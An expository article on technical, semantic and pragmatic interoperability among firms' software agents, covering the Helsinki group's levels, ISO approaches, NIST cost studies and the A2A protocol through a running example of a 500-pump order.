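# Technical, semantic and pragmatic interoperability among the software agents of networked enterprises

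## What does it take for software agents of different firms to work together?

Interoperability is the ability of independently built systems to exchange messages and act on them together. Firms have long had trouble achieving it because trading partners connect their ordering, design and delivery systems but seldom choose the same software. The problem is different when the connected systems are agents, meaning software that acts for an owner, takes initiative and can refuse a request.

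*Multi-tier agent architecture for open service ecosystems* (Kutvonen, 2012) treats a firm's business services as agents in this sense. A business service is software that offers something useful on a market, such as taking orders or booking freight. It can start an activity by itself, react to requests from other services, and work under policies that its owner sets. A program with a few dozen fixed rules and no machine learning could fit this description.

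Networked enterprises are independent firms that do joint business through connected information systems while each keeps control of its own systems. Leal (2019), in *Decision support for interoperability readiness in networked enterprises*, sorts such networks partly by who communicates with whom. In a supply chain, goods pass along a line of firms with stable roles. In an extended enterprise, all communication runs through one central firm. A virtual enterprise is a temporary union of firms of equal standing that looks like a single company to the customer. A dominant central firm can often tell the others which data format to use, which a firm among equals usually cannot do.

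### An order for 500 pumps

Suppose a manufacturer needs 500 pumps. Its purchasing agent sends an order to a supplier's sales agent and asks for delivery in 10 days. A carrier's agent arranges to collect and deliver the pumps. The order can go wrong in at least three ways.

Technical interoperability can fail when the manufacturer's system produces a different file layout from the one the supplier's system is built to read. The message arrives, but the sales agent cannot parse it to find the quantity or the part number.

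Semantic interoperability is missing if the sales agent reads every field correctly but interprets "10 days" differently from the purchasing agent. Suppose the purchasing agent counts calendar days and the sales agent counts working days. For an order placed on Monday the 1st, the manufacturer expects its pumps on Thursday the 11th, while the supplier plans for Monday the 15th. No error message appears, so the mistake may go unnoticed until a truck arrives at the supplier's loading dock and the pumps are not ready.

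In the third case, both sides understand the order in the same way, but the supplier declines it. Its stock may be too low, or its owner may have a rule against selling on credit to new customers. No software has malfunctioned, but there has been a failure of pragmatic interoperability, which concerns whether a partner is able and willing to act. Some refusals are to be expected, so the manufacturer mainly needs to learn of them early enough to buy elsewhere.

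Kutvonen defines interoperability as the capability to communicate information so as to exchange proposals, requests, results and commitments. This definition covers all three cases. A commitment is a promise that one agent owes to another, so interoperability in this sense requires much more than moving data between machines.

Interoperability also makes systems less dependent on each other than integration into one system does. Leal, following earlier authors, distinguishes the two by the effect of a broken connection. An integrated system loses much of its function when the flow of information stops. If the manufacturer and the supplier ran their warehouses from one shared database, an outage could halt both. If they only exchange orders, the supplier can keep selling to its other customers. Integrated systems must be interoperable, but the reverse is not required. Firms can also have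 interoperable systems without any joint project, or work closely on a joint project with systems that barely interoperate.

Coordination means arranging several agents' actions so that they fit together and serve a joint result. In Leal's account, the parties align their activities to get better results, though each may have its own goal and use its own resources. For the pumps, the truck has to arrive once the pallets are packed, and the factory has to have room for them on the day they come. Interoperable agents can exchange the information needed for such a timetable, but someone or some procedure still has to work it out.

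### Freedom of design, action and configuration

Interoperability is hard because each firm is free to make its own decisions. In their 2006 workshop paper *Interoperability in Service-Based Communities*, Ruokolainen and Kutvonen name three properties of systems that span several enterprises: heterogeneity, which is freedom of design; autonomy, which is freedom of action; and dynamism, which is freedom of configuration. They credit the list to Munindar Singh and co-authors. In *Protocols for Processes*, Singh, Chopra and colleagues (2004) criticised the business-process tools of the time for taking a logically centralised view, which treats a process that runs across several firms as the implementation of a single service.

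The first two ways of losing the pump order result from heterogeneity. The two firms designed their systems separately, so they lay out files and count days differently. Engineers can resolve many of these differences with translation software, provided they know what they are.

The refusal is possible because the partners are autonomous, and translation does not change that. As Kutvonen points out, no one can force an independent partner to take an action or to refrain from one. But partners can agree beforehand which actions will count as violations and what will follow from them. For example, the manufacturer can have a contract under which late shipment costs the supplier money.

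Dynamism means that two agents that completed an order in March may fail on an identical order in June. In the meantime, the supplier may have replaced its sales software, another carrier may have taken over from one that dropped out, or a change in the manufacturer's credit rating may have altered the supplier's willingness to sell. Dynamism is the property that most undermines solutions worked out once, by hand, for a known pair of partners.

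### Integrated, unified and federated approaches

Firms have tried to cope with these freedoms in different ways, and the usual classification goes back to ISO 14258, a standard on enterprise models from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). An enterprise model is a description that a computer can process of what a firm intends to accomplish and how it operates. It might record what an order contains and which steps follow it. *Industrial automation systems* (1999), the web edition of the standard first issued in 1998, distinguishes three ways to relate such models to each other.

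With integrated models, everyone interprets their own models against one standard form. The standard has to be as rich as all the models it covers, and ISO saw "enormous difficulties" in standardising large numbers of models this way. With unified models, owners keep their different models but agree on a metamodel, a common description one level up that establishes which elements of those models are equivalent. Software can then translate any model into any other, possibly with some loss of meaning.

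The federated approach assumes that nobody can impose such equivalence. Each party accommodates the other's models as it encounters them during the exchange. In ISO's brief outline, one process sends a query to another, the second presents its capabilities to communicate, and a mediation step looks for the best fit between the two. An agreed terminology would help, but the metamodel is not fixed in advance. ISO expected this situation to be more common in communication between enterprises, and wrote its rules for enterprise models assuming a federated situation. Federation still needs standards, but for interfaces rather than for the modelling constructs that a unified approach standardises.

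Ruokolainen and Kutvonen take over the three names and shift their meaning somewhat. They ask where the knowledge needed for interoperation sits.

In Ruokolainen and Kutvonen's integrated model, the knowledge that firms' systems need to work together is built into the software. A programmer at the manufacturer may write into the purchasing system that a particular supplier counts working days. The knowledge can also go into an adapter, which is separate software that converts one side's data for the other, or into middleware, a shared layer of communication software on which both firms run their applications. Ruokolainen and Kutvonen grant that hard-wiring the knowledge is cheap and easy if the system is certain never to change in any part. When something does change, the assumption about working days is hard to find in the code, and the supplier's staff may not know that it exists.

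In their unified model, the knowledge is in a shared description outside the software, which may be a published standard or a common design model. (ISO counts standards agreed among the model owners as a form of integration, so the two classifications do not match exactly.) The pump industry could publish an order form with a field for delivery time in calendar days, and each firm could build its systems to match. This deals with the second failure as well as the first. Ruokolainen and Kutvonen object that standardisation is slow compared with the pace of change in software, and that a standard may be too vague to ensure that systems work together. According to a study they cite, the specification of the event service in CORBA, a widely used middleware standard, was too ambiguous to guarantee that products from different vendors would work together or could replace one another.

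Their main objection would hold even for a perfect standard. Even if everyone reads an order form the same way, the manufacturer can't learn from it whether the supplier will accept this order today. That depends on the supplier's policies, which change and which the supplier may not publish. In their view, then, the integrated and unified models deal at least partly with heterogeneity but leave out autonomy and dynamism, and neither provides pragmatic interoperability.

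This is the argument for the federated model, in which each firm keeps its own models. The partners negotiate an agreement, software checks that their models are compatible, and monitoring compares each partner's behaviour with the contract while the collaboration runs. In the pump example, the two agents would agree during negotiation that "10 days" means calendar days, the supplier could refuse before anyone had booked a truck, and monitoring would detect a missed date as a breach of an explicit term.

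Ruokolainen and Kutvonen argue from design principles. They did not run the three models against each other and measure the results, and their conclusion depends on how much freedom the firms actually have. Leal, restating the three approaches from a later European framework, recommends the unified one for collaborative or networked enterprises. Much of this apparent disagreement probably comes from the kind of network each has in mind. Leal's thesis is about firms that prepare for collaboration ahead of time and so can agree on a common description, while Ruokolainen and Kutvonen are thinking of partners that may change while the system is running. For a manufacturer that has bought pumps from the same supplier for twenty years, the unified approach may well be enough, with refusals handled by telephone.

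The federated model also requires more agreement than its name suggests. Ruokolainen and Kutvonen rely on a shared metamodel, which ISO's version of federation does not assume, and they acknowledge that the approach needs extra infrastructure to publish the models and to control and monitor the collaborations. Kutvonen's group in Helsinki designed one such infrastructure, called Pilarcos.

### What poor interoperability cost US carmakers in the 1990s

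Whether interoperability is worth paying for depends on how much its failures cost. *Interoperability Cost Analysis of the U.S. Automotive Supply Chain* (Brunnermeier and Martin, 1999), an early study by the Research Triangle Institute for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), estimated that imperfect interoperability cost the industry at least $1 billion a year, or about 0.3% of the value of its shipments. The estimate covers design data (the digital drawings of parts that carmakers and suppliers send each other) but not purchase orders.

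The figure is based on interviews with ten companies: two of the three big US carmakers, five suppliers and three makers of tooling. In the first of their two methods, Brunnermeier and Martin asked the companies about each source of cost separately, scaled the answers up by the companies' share of industry revenue, and added the results.

| Source of cost | Annual cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing or re-entering unusable files | $908 million | 86% |
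| Delay to new models | $90 million | 9% |
| Prevention, such as duplicate software and outside translation | $53 million | 5% |
| Total | $1.05 billion | 100% |

For the second method, executives estimated the percentage by which the cost of designing and manufacturing a car would fall if data exchange never caused trouble. Applying their answers to the industry's yearly spending on redesign, about $32 billion, and adding the same $90 million for delay gave a total of $1.02 billion.

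The two totals are close because large differences in opposite directions happen to cancel, so their closeness is weaker evidence that the estimates are credible than Brunnermeier and Martin took it to be. The second total leaves out the carmakers' costs other than delay, which came to about $250 million by the first method, because the carmakers did not answer the second question. The suppliers' costs were about $240 million by the first method and almost $900 million by the second. The tooling firms' costs were about $470 million by the first method, but only some tens of millions if one multiplies out the shares that the second method uses.

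The scaling was also rough. The three tooling companies accounted for about 2% of their sector, so Brunnermeier and Martin multiplied the companies' answers by 50. They said the sample was not statistically representative, but considered the total conservative because it omits small suppliers and some of the industry's spending on solutions. The study can support little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

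The study's account of how the costs arose is more solid and fits the argument about autonomy. Carmakers had tried to eliminate the problem by dictating which software their suppliers used. Chrysler, for example, required all its direct suppliers to use a design program called CATIA for their Chrysler work, while Ford was moving to a different program. A supplier with both customers had to buy and maintain both systems and train its engineers on each. The study estimated that duplicate software cost suppliers and tooling firms over $30 million a year and cost the carmakers nothing.

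Direct translation between programs scaled badly because every pair of sending and receiving systems needs its own translator. Ten systems that all exchange files with each other need 90 one-way translators, but they need 20 if each system translates only to and from a neutral format.

STEP, an ISO standard for product data, provided such a format, and people across the industry agreed that a neutral format was the most promising solution. Brunnermeier and Martin found that the industry had still been slow to adopt it. The carmakers thought that their direct suppliers should invest more in it, while the suppliers replied that they lacked the resources and that the carmakers would benefit too. Vendors of design software had reason to prefer that everyone standardise on their own product, and no firm could settle the matter for the others.

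A later report for NIST, *Economic Impact of Inadequate Infrastructure for Supply Chain Integration* (White, O'Connor and Rowe, 2004), deals with exchanges closer to the pump order, those in which firms share information about inventory, scheduling and accounting. According to NIST's announcement, *Lack of supply chain standards costing billions of dollars*, poor interoperability of this kind cost the car industry over $5 billion a year and the electronics industry just under $3.9 billion, roughly 1.2% of the value of shipments. Only a handful of firms came close to ideal exchange of information with even some of their partners.

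## What are the technical, semantic and pragmatic levels, and where do they come from?

The pump order could fail because the sales agent could not parse the file, because the two firms counted days differently, or because the supplier declined to sell. Much of the vocabulary for distinguishing such failures comes from semiotics, the study of signs. The American philosopher Charles Morris divided the field into three branches in *Foundations of the Theory of Signs* (1938). Syntax, which Morris called syntactics, concerns how signs relate to one another. Semantics concerns how signs relate to the things they stand for, and pragmatics concerns how signs relate to their interpreters.

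A notice on a warehouse door reads "Deliveries 8–12". Syntax covers the rule that a time range has a start, a dash and an end. Semantics covers what the numbers stand for, which is hours of the morning. Pragmatics covers how a reader responds, as when a driver reads the notice at one o'clock and turns the truck round.

Computer scientists adopted the terms "syntax" and "semantics" early, for the grammar of a programming language and for what its programs compute. Heinz Zemanek of IBM's Vienna laboratory applied all three branches to programming languages in 1966, but the field was slower to adopt pragmatics. In *Ontology, Metadata, and Semiotics*, Sowa complained that some proposals for describing data on the internet covered only the signs and left out the things they represent and the agents, "human, animal, or robot", that interpret them. He recommended Morris's three branches as a guide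 for organising metadata (data about data) and ontologies (formal accounts of the concepts in a domain and their relations).

Morris's scheme starts with a sign that somebody is already looking at, so it has no branch for whether the sign arrives, which is a gap for a network engineer. Information systems researchers filled the gap by adding levels. The six-level version usually credited to Ronald Stamper has a physical and an empirical level below syntax (roughly, the cable and the reliability of the signal) and a social level above pragmatics. The Helsinki group kept three levels but replaced Morris's syntax with "technical".

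Morris probably influenced the group indirectly. Ruokolainen and Kutvonen do not cite him, and Kutvonen names other influences. One is the theory of speech acts, which are utterances that perform an action, such as promising or requesting. Another is deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Both are about action, which helps to explain why the Helsinki group's pragmatic level is about what partners will do.

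### The Helsinki definitions

Ruokolainen and Kutvonen define technical interoperability as the ability to transport messages from one application to another. This definition alone doesn't require the receiving application to be able to parse the message, but they also count compatible service signatures as a technical matter. A signature lists the operations that a service offers and the form of its input and output data, so parsing belongs to the technical level too.

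Semantic interoperability means that senders and receivers understand the content of a message in the same way. This includes how the message represents information, such as whether "10 days" means calendar days, and the sequence of messages. Suppose the purchasing agent waits for a confirmation before it books a crew to unload the pumps, but the sales agent never sends one because the supplier treats the dispatch notice as acceptance. Each agent reads every message it receives correctly, but they disagree about what stage the deal has reached, and no crew is there when the truck arrives. In the Helsinki scheme this is a semantic failure, which makes some sense because what "accepted" means depends on which offer came before it.

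Pragmatic interoperability is the willingness of the partners to perform the actions that the collaboration needs. "Willingness" is broader here than in ordinary English, because it covers whether a partner is capable of the requested action as well as whether its policies make the action preferable for the enterprise. For example, a supplier may lack the stock to fill an order, or its policies may forbid credit for new customers. Either problem leaves the manufacturer without its pumps, but it can respond to a shortage by splitting the order between two suppliers and to a credit ban by offering to pay in advance.

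### Five levels, divided by who decides

Ruokolainen and Kutvonen also divide interoperability more finely, into five levels. Their criterion is who has to decide whether interoperation is possible.

| Level | What has to fit | Which of the three | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Connections, communication, encoding of data | Technical | Whoever selects and configures the middleware |
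| Service | Signatures and document structures, meaning, behaviour | Technical and semantic | The two partners |
| Community | Quality of service, failure handling, overall architecture | Technical and semantic | All participants together |
| Organisation | Business rules and policies | Pragmatic | The enterprises, by negotiation |
| Business | Strategies, intentions, legislation | Pragmatic | Top management and lawmakers |

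They state explicitly that service-level decisions are bilateral and community-level decisions are multilateral. The other entries in the last column follow from what each level contains.

Ruokolainen and Kutvonen use "community" to mean the group of services that take part in one collaboration. It needs a level of its own because partners that fit together in pairs may not fit as a group. Suppose the supplier releases the pallets only after the manufacturer has paid, the manufacturer pays only after the carrier reports a pickup, and the carrier cannot pick up pallets that the supplier has not released. Each pair of agents can exchange messages without trouble, but the pumps never leave the warehouse because each partner is waiting for another. Ruokolainen and Kutvonen treat architecture of this kind and the handling of failures as semantic. They treat non-functional properties, such as how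 secure or available a service has to be, as technical.

The top two levels make up pragmatic interoperability. Business rules include price discounts for certain classes of customer, while policies define what an organisation requires, permits or forbids. The organisation level is the highest one at which firms write rules and policies in a form that software can use. Strategy and legislation usually affect the agents only indirectly. For example, a sales agent may have a rule against shipping to certain countries but no information about the export law behind it.

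In *An Ontology of Interoperability in Inter-Enterprise Communities*, Ruokolainen, Naudet and Latour later reduced the five levels to four by merging the organisation level into the business level, but they kept the three broad definitions unchanged.

### Two meanings of "pragmatic"

Many researchers outside Helsinki use "pragmatic interoperability" to mean something else. In 2010, Asuncion and van Sinderen published a systematic review of its definitions, a type of review in which researchers search the literature by a stated procedure. They then extracted the concepts from the definitions and sorted them into categories. They cite a guide to systematic reviews by Barbara Kitchenham and a handbook of grounded theory, an approach in which researchers derive categories from the material, as sources for their methods. The works they cite range from military simulation to medical records and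 digital libraries.

The definitions fell into two groups. At the system level, pragmatic interoperability essentially means that the communicating systems share an understanding of a message's intended and actual use in a given context. At the business level, it also covers whether the firms' intentions, rules and policies are compatible, and how the firms build and maintain trust. The Helsinki definition belongs in the business-level group because it includes policies. Asuncion and van Sinderen saw some agreement within each group but no general agreement between the two.

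The system-level meaning has several variants. A later survey by the same pair, *Towards Pragmatic Interoperability in the New Enterprise*, defines pragmatic interoperability as a match between the intended and the actual effect of exchanging messages. *Defining Interoperability*, which proposes a universal definition, also requires messages to achieve their intended effects. In modelling and simulation (M&S), *Implementation of Formal Standard for Interoperability in M&S/Systems of Systems Integration* (Mittal, Zeigler and Risco-Martin, 2009) gives an easily applied test, which is that the receiver has to react to the message as the sender intends. Their example is troops in the field obeying an order as their commander meant it.

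The supplier's refusal passes the system-level test because the sales agent treated the message as a firm order, which is what the purchasing agent meant. It fails the business-level test because the sales agent then checked the order against the supplier's credit rule and turned it down.

Conversely, the Helsinki requirement can be met even when a message is not used as its sender intended. Suppose that a month before ordering, the manufacturer sends a forecast that it will need 500 pumps, so that the supplier can plan its production. The supplier has the capacity and none of its policies prevents it from helping, so it is able and willing to do everything the manufacturer wants, and the requirement is met. But its system treats forecasts as orders, so it delivers 500 pumps before the factory has room for them.

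This could also be called a semantic failure, since the two firms may disagree about what "forecast" means. The boundary between the semantic and pragmatic levels is blurry, because if the firms add a field containing "do not ship", the intended use becomes part of the content.

Another difficulty with definitions based on intended effects is that they depend on how the intention is described. The refusal defeats the purchasing agent's purpose if that purpose was to obtain pumps, but fulfils it if the purpose was to get a prompt and reliable answer. This hardly matters in a chain of command, where troops are not supposed to decide whether an order suits them. Independent firms routinely refuse each other's requests, so it helps to have a word for whether a partner is able and willing to fulfil them. That is a reason to use "pragmatic" for the Helsinki meaning and "used as intended" for the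 other. Morris's definition, the relation of signs to their interpreters, is broad enough to cover both.

### 36 types and 117 definitions

A much larger study, *Systems Interoperability Types* by Maciel, Valle and colleagues (2023), seems to contradict Asuncion and van Sinderen. It is a tertiary study, meaning a review of reviews. The researchers found 586 publications and kept 37 literature reviews published between January 2012 and February 2023. From these they collected 36 types of interoperability with 117 definitions. Semantic interoperability appeared in 30 of the 37 reviews, technical in 20, organisational in 15 and syntactic in 12.

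The count is 36 partly because they were cautious about merging types. They kept "business", "process" and "business process" interoperability separate because the definitions differed slightly. They also included reviews of every quality, with scores from 0.5 to 4 on a four-point scale, to get a complete picture of how people use the terms.

They then judged how stable each type's definitions were. Only eight types had definitions that agreed well across several reviews. Another 21 appeared in so few reviews, typically one or two, that disagreement had little chance to show. "Data" interoperability was the least stable, with six inconsistent definitions.

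Surprisingly, pragmatic interoperability is one of the eight stable types. There is little evidence for this, since only three of the 37 reviews mention it. One of them, *Towards pragmatic interoperability to support collaboration* (Neiva, David and colleagues, 2016), is devoted to the subject but had only 13 studies to draw on.

The definition that Maciel and colleagues report is also the system-level one, about sharing the context, intention and effect of a message exchange. Much of what the Helsinki group calls pragmatic appears under other headings: business process alignment under "organisational" interoperability, enterprise policies under "legal", and business rule matching under a separate type called "rules". The apparent consensus on "pragmatic" may therefore be due in good part to this sorting, and it does not show that researchers have settled whether pragmatic interoperability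 includes willingness.

### Rival schemes

Maciel and colleagues also found 13 models and six frameworks that arrange types of interoperability, usually as a hierarchy. They doubt that legal and cultural matters fit into a hierarchy. The model that came up most often in the reviews is the Levels of Conceptual Interoperability Model. It comes from military simulation, where engineers connect separately built models of things such as tanks and sensors.

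*The Levels of Conceptual Interoperability Model* (Tolk and Muguira, 2003) had five levels, numbered 0 to 4, that described how well engineers had documented and aligned their systems' data. The model did not yet use Morris's terms. At level 0, only the original system can use the data. At level 4, engineers have also documented the conceptual model behind the data, including relations that the program code leaves out. Tolk and Muguira give the example of new armour that makes a tank harder to destroy and also changes its infrared image. Two simulations can agree on how to represent both quantities and still go wrong, because neither specifies that the two changes occur together.

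Tolk, Diallo and Turnitsa's *Applying the Levels of Conceptual Interoperability Model* describes a version with seven levels: none, technical, syntactic, semantic, pragmatic, dynamic and conceptual. At the technical level, systems can exchange bits and bytes. The syntactic level adds a common format, and the semantic level adds a shared meaning. At the pragmatic level, each system is aware of the other's methods and procedures, and so of the context in which the other will use the data. At the dynamic level, systems can also follow changes in each other's state and assumptions over time, and at the conceptual level their underlying assumptions about the world are aligned. None of the levels covers refusal, presumably because simulated objects have no owners who might object to a message.

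Mittal and colleagues use three linguistic levels, syntactic, semantic and pragmatic, which are closer to Morris's. They include network transport in the syntactic level.

The European Interoperability Framework is meant for public administrations, and its four layers are legal, organisational, semantic and technical. Law has its own layer because conflicting legislation may prevent two countries' agencies from sharing a record, however well their systems match.

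ISO 11354, a standard on interoperability between manufacturing enterprises, uses three axes instead of a series of levels. It builds on a framework from INTEROP, a European research network. The first axis lists what has to interoperate: data, services, processes or the business as a whole. The second lists the kinds of barrier, which can be conceptual, technological or organisational. The third lists the integrated, unified and federated approaches. The supplier's credit rule would count as an organisational barrier at the business level.

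| Scheme | Syntax | Message order | Organisation | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki group | Technical | Semantic | Pragmatic | Pragmatic, mostly implicit |
| Levels of Conceptual Interoperability Model | Own level | Syntactic for the order of data, pragmatic for workflow | No level | No level |
| Linguistic levels in simulation | Own level, with transport | No separate level | No separate level | No level |
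| European Interoperability Framework | Semantic | Organisational, as part of business processes | Own layer | Own layer |
| ISO 11354 | Conceptual barrier | Process | Organisational barrier | No category |

Message order is the hardest item to place, and it comes up twice in *The Levels of Conceptual Interoperability Model* (Wang, Tolk and Wang, 2009). Wang, Tolk and Wang expect systems at the syntactic level to exchange the right forms of data in the right order, and they require a common workflow model at the pragmatic level. The two levels partly concern different kinds of order. A rule that the part number comes before the quantity concerns the layout of one message, whereas a rule that payment follows delivery concerns the course of a deal.

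Calling a product "semantically interoperable" under the European framework covers the format and meaning of data, but under the Helsinki definition it should also cover the sequence of messages. A buyer who assumes the Helsinki definition when the product meets only the European one could end up with agents that interpret every document correctly but still wait for each other indefinitely.

### Finding the fault and the people who can mend it

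A firm can reasonably choose among these schemes according to its purpose, since none is the only correct way to divide interoperability. One purpose is to locate faults, and Ruokolainen and colleagues built their levels into an ontology of interoperability problems so that software or an engineer can record which part of a system a problem occurs in. Another is to work out who has to agree before anyone can fix a fault, which was the criterion behind the five levels.

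Suppose the 500 pumps have not arrived on the 11th. If the supplier's system rejected the file, the two IT departments can probably fix the problem together. If the sales agent read the file but planned for the 15th, the people who buy and sell, not the programmers, should first agree whether the contract means calendar days or working days, because the choice affects production plans and possibly penalties. Programmers can then write a conversion between the two. If the credit rule blocked the order, programmers have nothing to repair, but the supplier's management can change the rule or make an exception, and the manufacturer can offer different terms.

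Ruokolainen and colleagues also distinguish between remedies available before a problem occurs and those available afterwards. Before a collaboration starts, firms can agree on compatible platforms, for instance, and an adapter can often translate between documents that differ in structure or vocabulary. Once the collaboration is running, it may be too late to rebuild a platform and try again, or the partner may not allow it. The partners then have to make up for the failure by other means, such as taking the order by telephone.

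Software can search for terms that satisfy both sides' policies. If the supplier wants at least 40% of the price in advance and the manufacturer's agent may prepay up to 50%, any figure from 40% to 50% will do. If no terms satisfy both, a rule about which policies take priority may settle the conflict, provided someone with the authority to write one has done so.

Wang and colleagues distinguish a descriptive use of their model, which shows the gaps in existing systems, from a prescriptive use, which sets requirements for systems not yet built. A higher level is not always necessary. Tolk and Muguira thought that a simulation that only supplies data to another could stop at level 2 of their original model, where the meaning of the data is unambiguous. Training exercises would often need level 3, so that differences in how the simulators behave do not give one side an unfair advantage. Only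 analysis and experimentation, such as the search for the best solution to a real problem, would need level 4.

A fault can also show up on a different level from its cause. Ruokolainen and colleagues call it heterogeneity when two things of the same kind do not match, such as two document formats, and misalignment when one thing constrains another of a different kind. Suppose the supplier's management decides that all orders must arrive over an encrypted channel, which the manufacturer's system does not support. The manufacturer's engineers see a failed connection and look for a technical fault. They could spend weeks adding encryption, when a temporary exemption from the supplier's management might get the pumps shipped the same day.

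## What must two agents share before a message can pass between them?

Before the sales agent can interpret the order for 500 pumps, it has to receive the order in a form it can parse. This requires a network connection, but the two firms' systems also have to match on several other points, and a mismatch on any of them can make the order fail.

The manufacturer's purchasing agent first has to find a supplier. Without a directory to search, it can only buy from firms that somebody has already entered by hand. It also needs a current address for the supplier's sales agent. If the supplier moves its ordering system to a new address but leaves the old server running, the purchasing agent may send the order to the old server, which accepts it although nobody at the supplier checks that server any more.

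Transport is the means of carrying the bytes, such as the encrypted connections that web browsers use. If the sales agent accepts only a kind of connection that the manufacturer's firewall blocks, no order gets through. The agents must also share an encoding, which determines how bytes represent text and numbers, and a schema, which lists the fields of a message and the type of value in each. With the wrong encoding, the whole order is unreadable. A schema mismatch can be harder to notice. If the order has a field called "qty" but the sales agent's schema calls it "quantity", the agent may reject the order or use a default quantity of one pump.

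Each agent also needs authentication, which establishes who the sender is, and authorisation, which determines what that sender may do. Without them, a fraudster could order 500 pumps in the manufacturer's name, or pose as the supplier and collect the prepayment.

Reliable delivery is difficult because a dropped connection can leave the sender unsure whether its message arrived. If the connection drops after the purchasing agent sends an order but before it receives a reply, the network may have lost either the order or the reply. The agent may get no pumps if it does nothing, but if it resends the order, the supplier may fill it twice and deliver 1,000. The usual remedy is to give every message a unique identifier so that the receiver can recognise a repeat, which works only if the receiver checks the identifiers.

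Error messages matter because the right response depends on the fault. Retrying in ten minutes makes sense if the supplier's database is down but is useless if the part number is malformed. Finally, the two sides need compatible versions of all these conventions and a way to detect mismatches. Otherwise, an upgrade at either firm can stop orders between them.

### From CORBA to Agentcities

CORBA lets a program call an operation on another machine almost as if the operation were part of the same program. The Object Management Group, an industry consortium, first published CORBA in 1991. Developers describe each operation in a common interface language. From 1996, a standard protocol called IIOP carried the calls between different vendors' products.

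An interface description fixes the form of a call but can leave the resulting behaviour unspecified. The CORBA Event Service, Ruokolainen and Kutvonen's example of an ambiguous standard, passes notices from the programs that produce them to the programs that use them. Suppose a standard of this kind does not specify what happens to a notice when the receiver is offline. One product might store the supplier's dispatch notice until the manufacturer's system is running again, while another discards it. Both products would conform to the standard, but the difference could keep them from working together.

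The web services of the early 2000s had a message format (SOAP), a language for describing services (WSDL) and a design for public directories (UDDI). Vendors again interpreted the specifications differently, and in 2002 they founded an organisation to publish narrower rules. IBM, Microsoft and SAP closed their public directories in 2006, but many firms kept using SOAP with partners they already knew.

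The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), founded in 1996, wrote standards specifically for agents. A FIPA agent has a name and a list of transport addresses, so it can move without changing its name. Each message has an envelope that states the sender, the receiver and the encoding of the contents, so the system hosting the agent can forward the message without reading what is inside. The message itself is labelled with the kind of speech act it performs, such as a request. Messages can travel over CORBA's IIOP or over HTTP, and a directory service lists what each agent offers.

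Researchers tested these standards on a public test bed called Agentcities. *Agent Communication Semantics for Open Environments*, by Willmott, Dale and Charlton, describes its state in about 2002. Over 100 organisations in 20 countries were involved in Agentcities projects. The network had 40 registered platforms (systems that host agents), and about 30 of them ran regularly. Most of the work had gone into this infrastructure, and participants were only beginning to develop services for it. Willmott and colleagues expected communication to be "fragmented, inconsistent" at first and to need considerable human intervention. Agentcities is therefore better evidence that many organisations could connect their platforms than that their agents could do business with each other.

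### How A2A describes an agent

The most widely backed current standard for communication between agents is the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). Google released it in April 2025, and its first stable version, 1.0, followed in March 2026. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines the client as the agent that makes a request and the server as the agent that does the work. These roles apply to one exchange only, so the sales agent is the server when it receives the pump order and can be the client when it books the carrier.

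A2A treats the server as opaque, so the client has no access to its tools, memory or plans. According to Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026), the client gets a card, a task identifier and the states the task passes through. This suits independent firms, because the supplier can take orders without showing customers its stock records or credit rules. But the purchasing agent depends on what the sales agent reports. If the order's status is "working", the supplier may be packing pumps or may not have started.

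The card is a file in JSON, a common text format for structured data. It gives the agent's name, provider, addresses, login requirements and skills. Each skill has a description, keywords and sometimes sample requests. The supplier's card might describe one skill as "takes orders for industrial pumps". The standard place for the card is a fixed path on the owner's web domain, so a client must already know the domain to find it there. To find an unknown supplier, the purchasing agent needs a registry of cards. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) still listed the consolidation of registry efforts as a roadmap item.

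The supplier can sign its card. It first puts the text into a standard form, so that spacing and field order don't affect the signature, and then computes a signature from that form with a private key. The purchasing agent puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. If somebody has altered the supplier's address on the way, the check fails.

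Signing is optional, and the A2A Protocol specification recommends but does not require that clients check a signature before they trust a card. A signature can include a web address for the public key, so an impostor could sign a false card and point to its own key. The purchasing agent therefore needs an independent reason to trust the key, such as a stored list of known suppliers' keys. A genuine signature shows where the card came from, but not whether the supplier can deliver 500 pumps.

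A2A can run over three transports, which the specification calls bindings. JSON-RPC and HTTP+JSON both send JSON text over web connections, while gRPC uses a more compact binary format. An agent that offers several bindings must provide the same functions on each, and its card lists them in order of preference. The client uses the first one it supports. If it supports none of them, the two agents can't exchange messages, even though both follow A2A. A hosting provider may narrow the choice further. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, requires JSON-RPC from the A2A servers that run on its agent platform.

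A2A relies on existing web security for authentication. The server must check the client's credentials on every request, but the client obtains those credentials outside the protocol. The manufacturer might receive them when it opens an account with the supplier. Two firms that have never dealt with each other must therefore arrange credentials before their agents can trade, unless the supplier accepts a login that the manufacturer already has with a third party.

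### The pump order as an A2A task

The purchasing agent fetches the supplier's card, chooses a binding and sends a message. The message has its own identifier and one or more parts, each holding text, a file, a link or structured data. The order could be structured data with a part number, a quantity of 500 and a delivery time of 10 days. A2A accepts any valid JSON for structured data, so the firms have to agree separately on the fields of an order. Luca Muscariello, an engineer at Cisco, described A2A in the Linux Foundation announcement as "the syntactic layer" for communication between agents.

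The sales agent can answer a simple question directly. For an order, it would normally create a task, which is A2A's unit of work, and return an identifier for it. A task has one of nine states, one of which is a placeholder for an unknown state. The other eight could apply to the pump order as follows.

| State | Pump order |
|---|---|
| Submitted | The sales agent has acknowledged the order |
| Working | The supplier is processing it |
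| Input required | The sales agent asks which loading dock to use |
| Authorisation required | The sales agent needs access to the manufacturer's delivery calendar |
| Completed | The supplier has finished the task |
| Failed | An error ended the task |
| Cancelled | The task ended early, for example at the manufacturer's request |
| Rejected | The sales agent decided not to fill the order |

The last four states are final. To answer the question about the loading dock, the purchasing agent sends another message with the same task identifier, and the work continues. Once the task is completed, it accepts no more messages. If the manufacturer then wants 100 more pumps, its agent has to start a new task, which can refer to the old one. The firms also have to agree between themselves whether "completed" means that the supplier has booked the order or that the pumps have arrived.

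The sales agent can use the "rejected" state when it can't do the work or when it won't, either at the start or after work has begun. It may attach an explanation but does not have to, so the manufacturer may learn that it will get no pumps without learning whether the reason was low stock or the credit rule. The sales agent returns an error instead if, for example, the purchasing agent asks about a task that does not exist or sends an unsupported file type.

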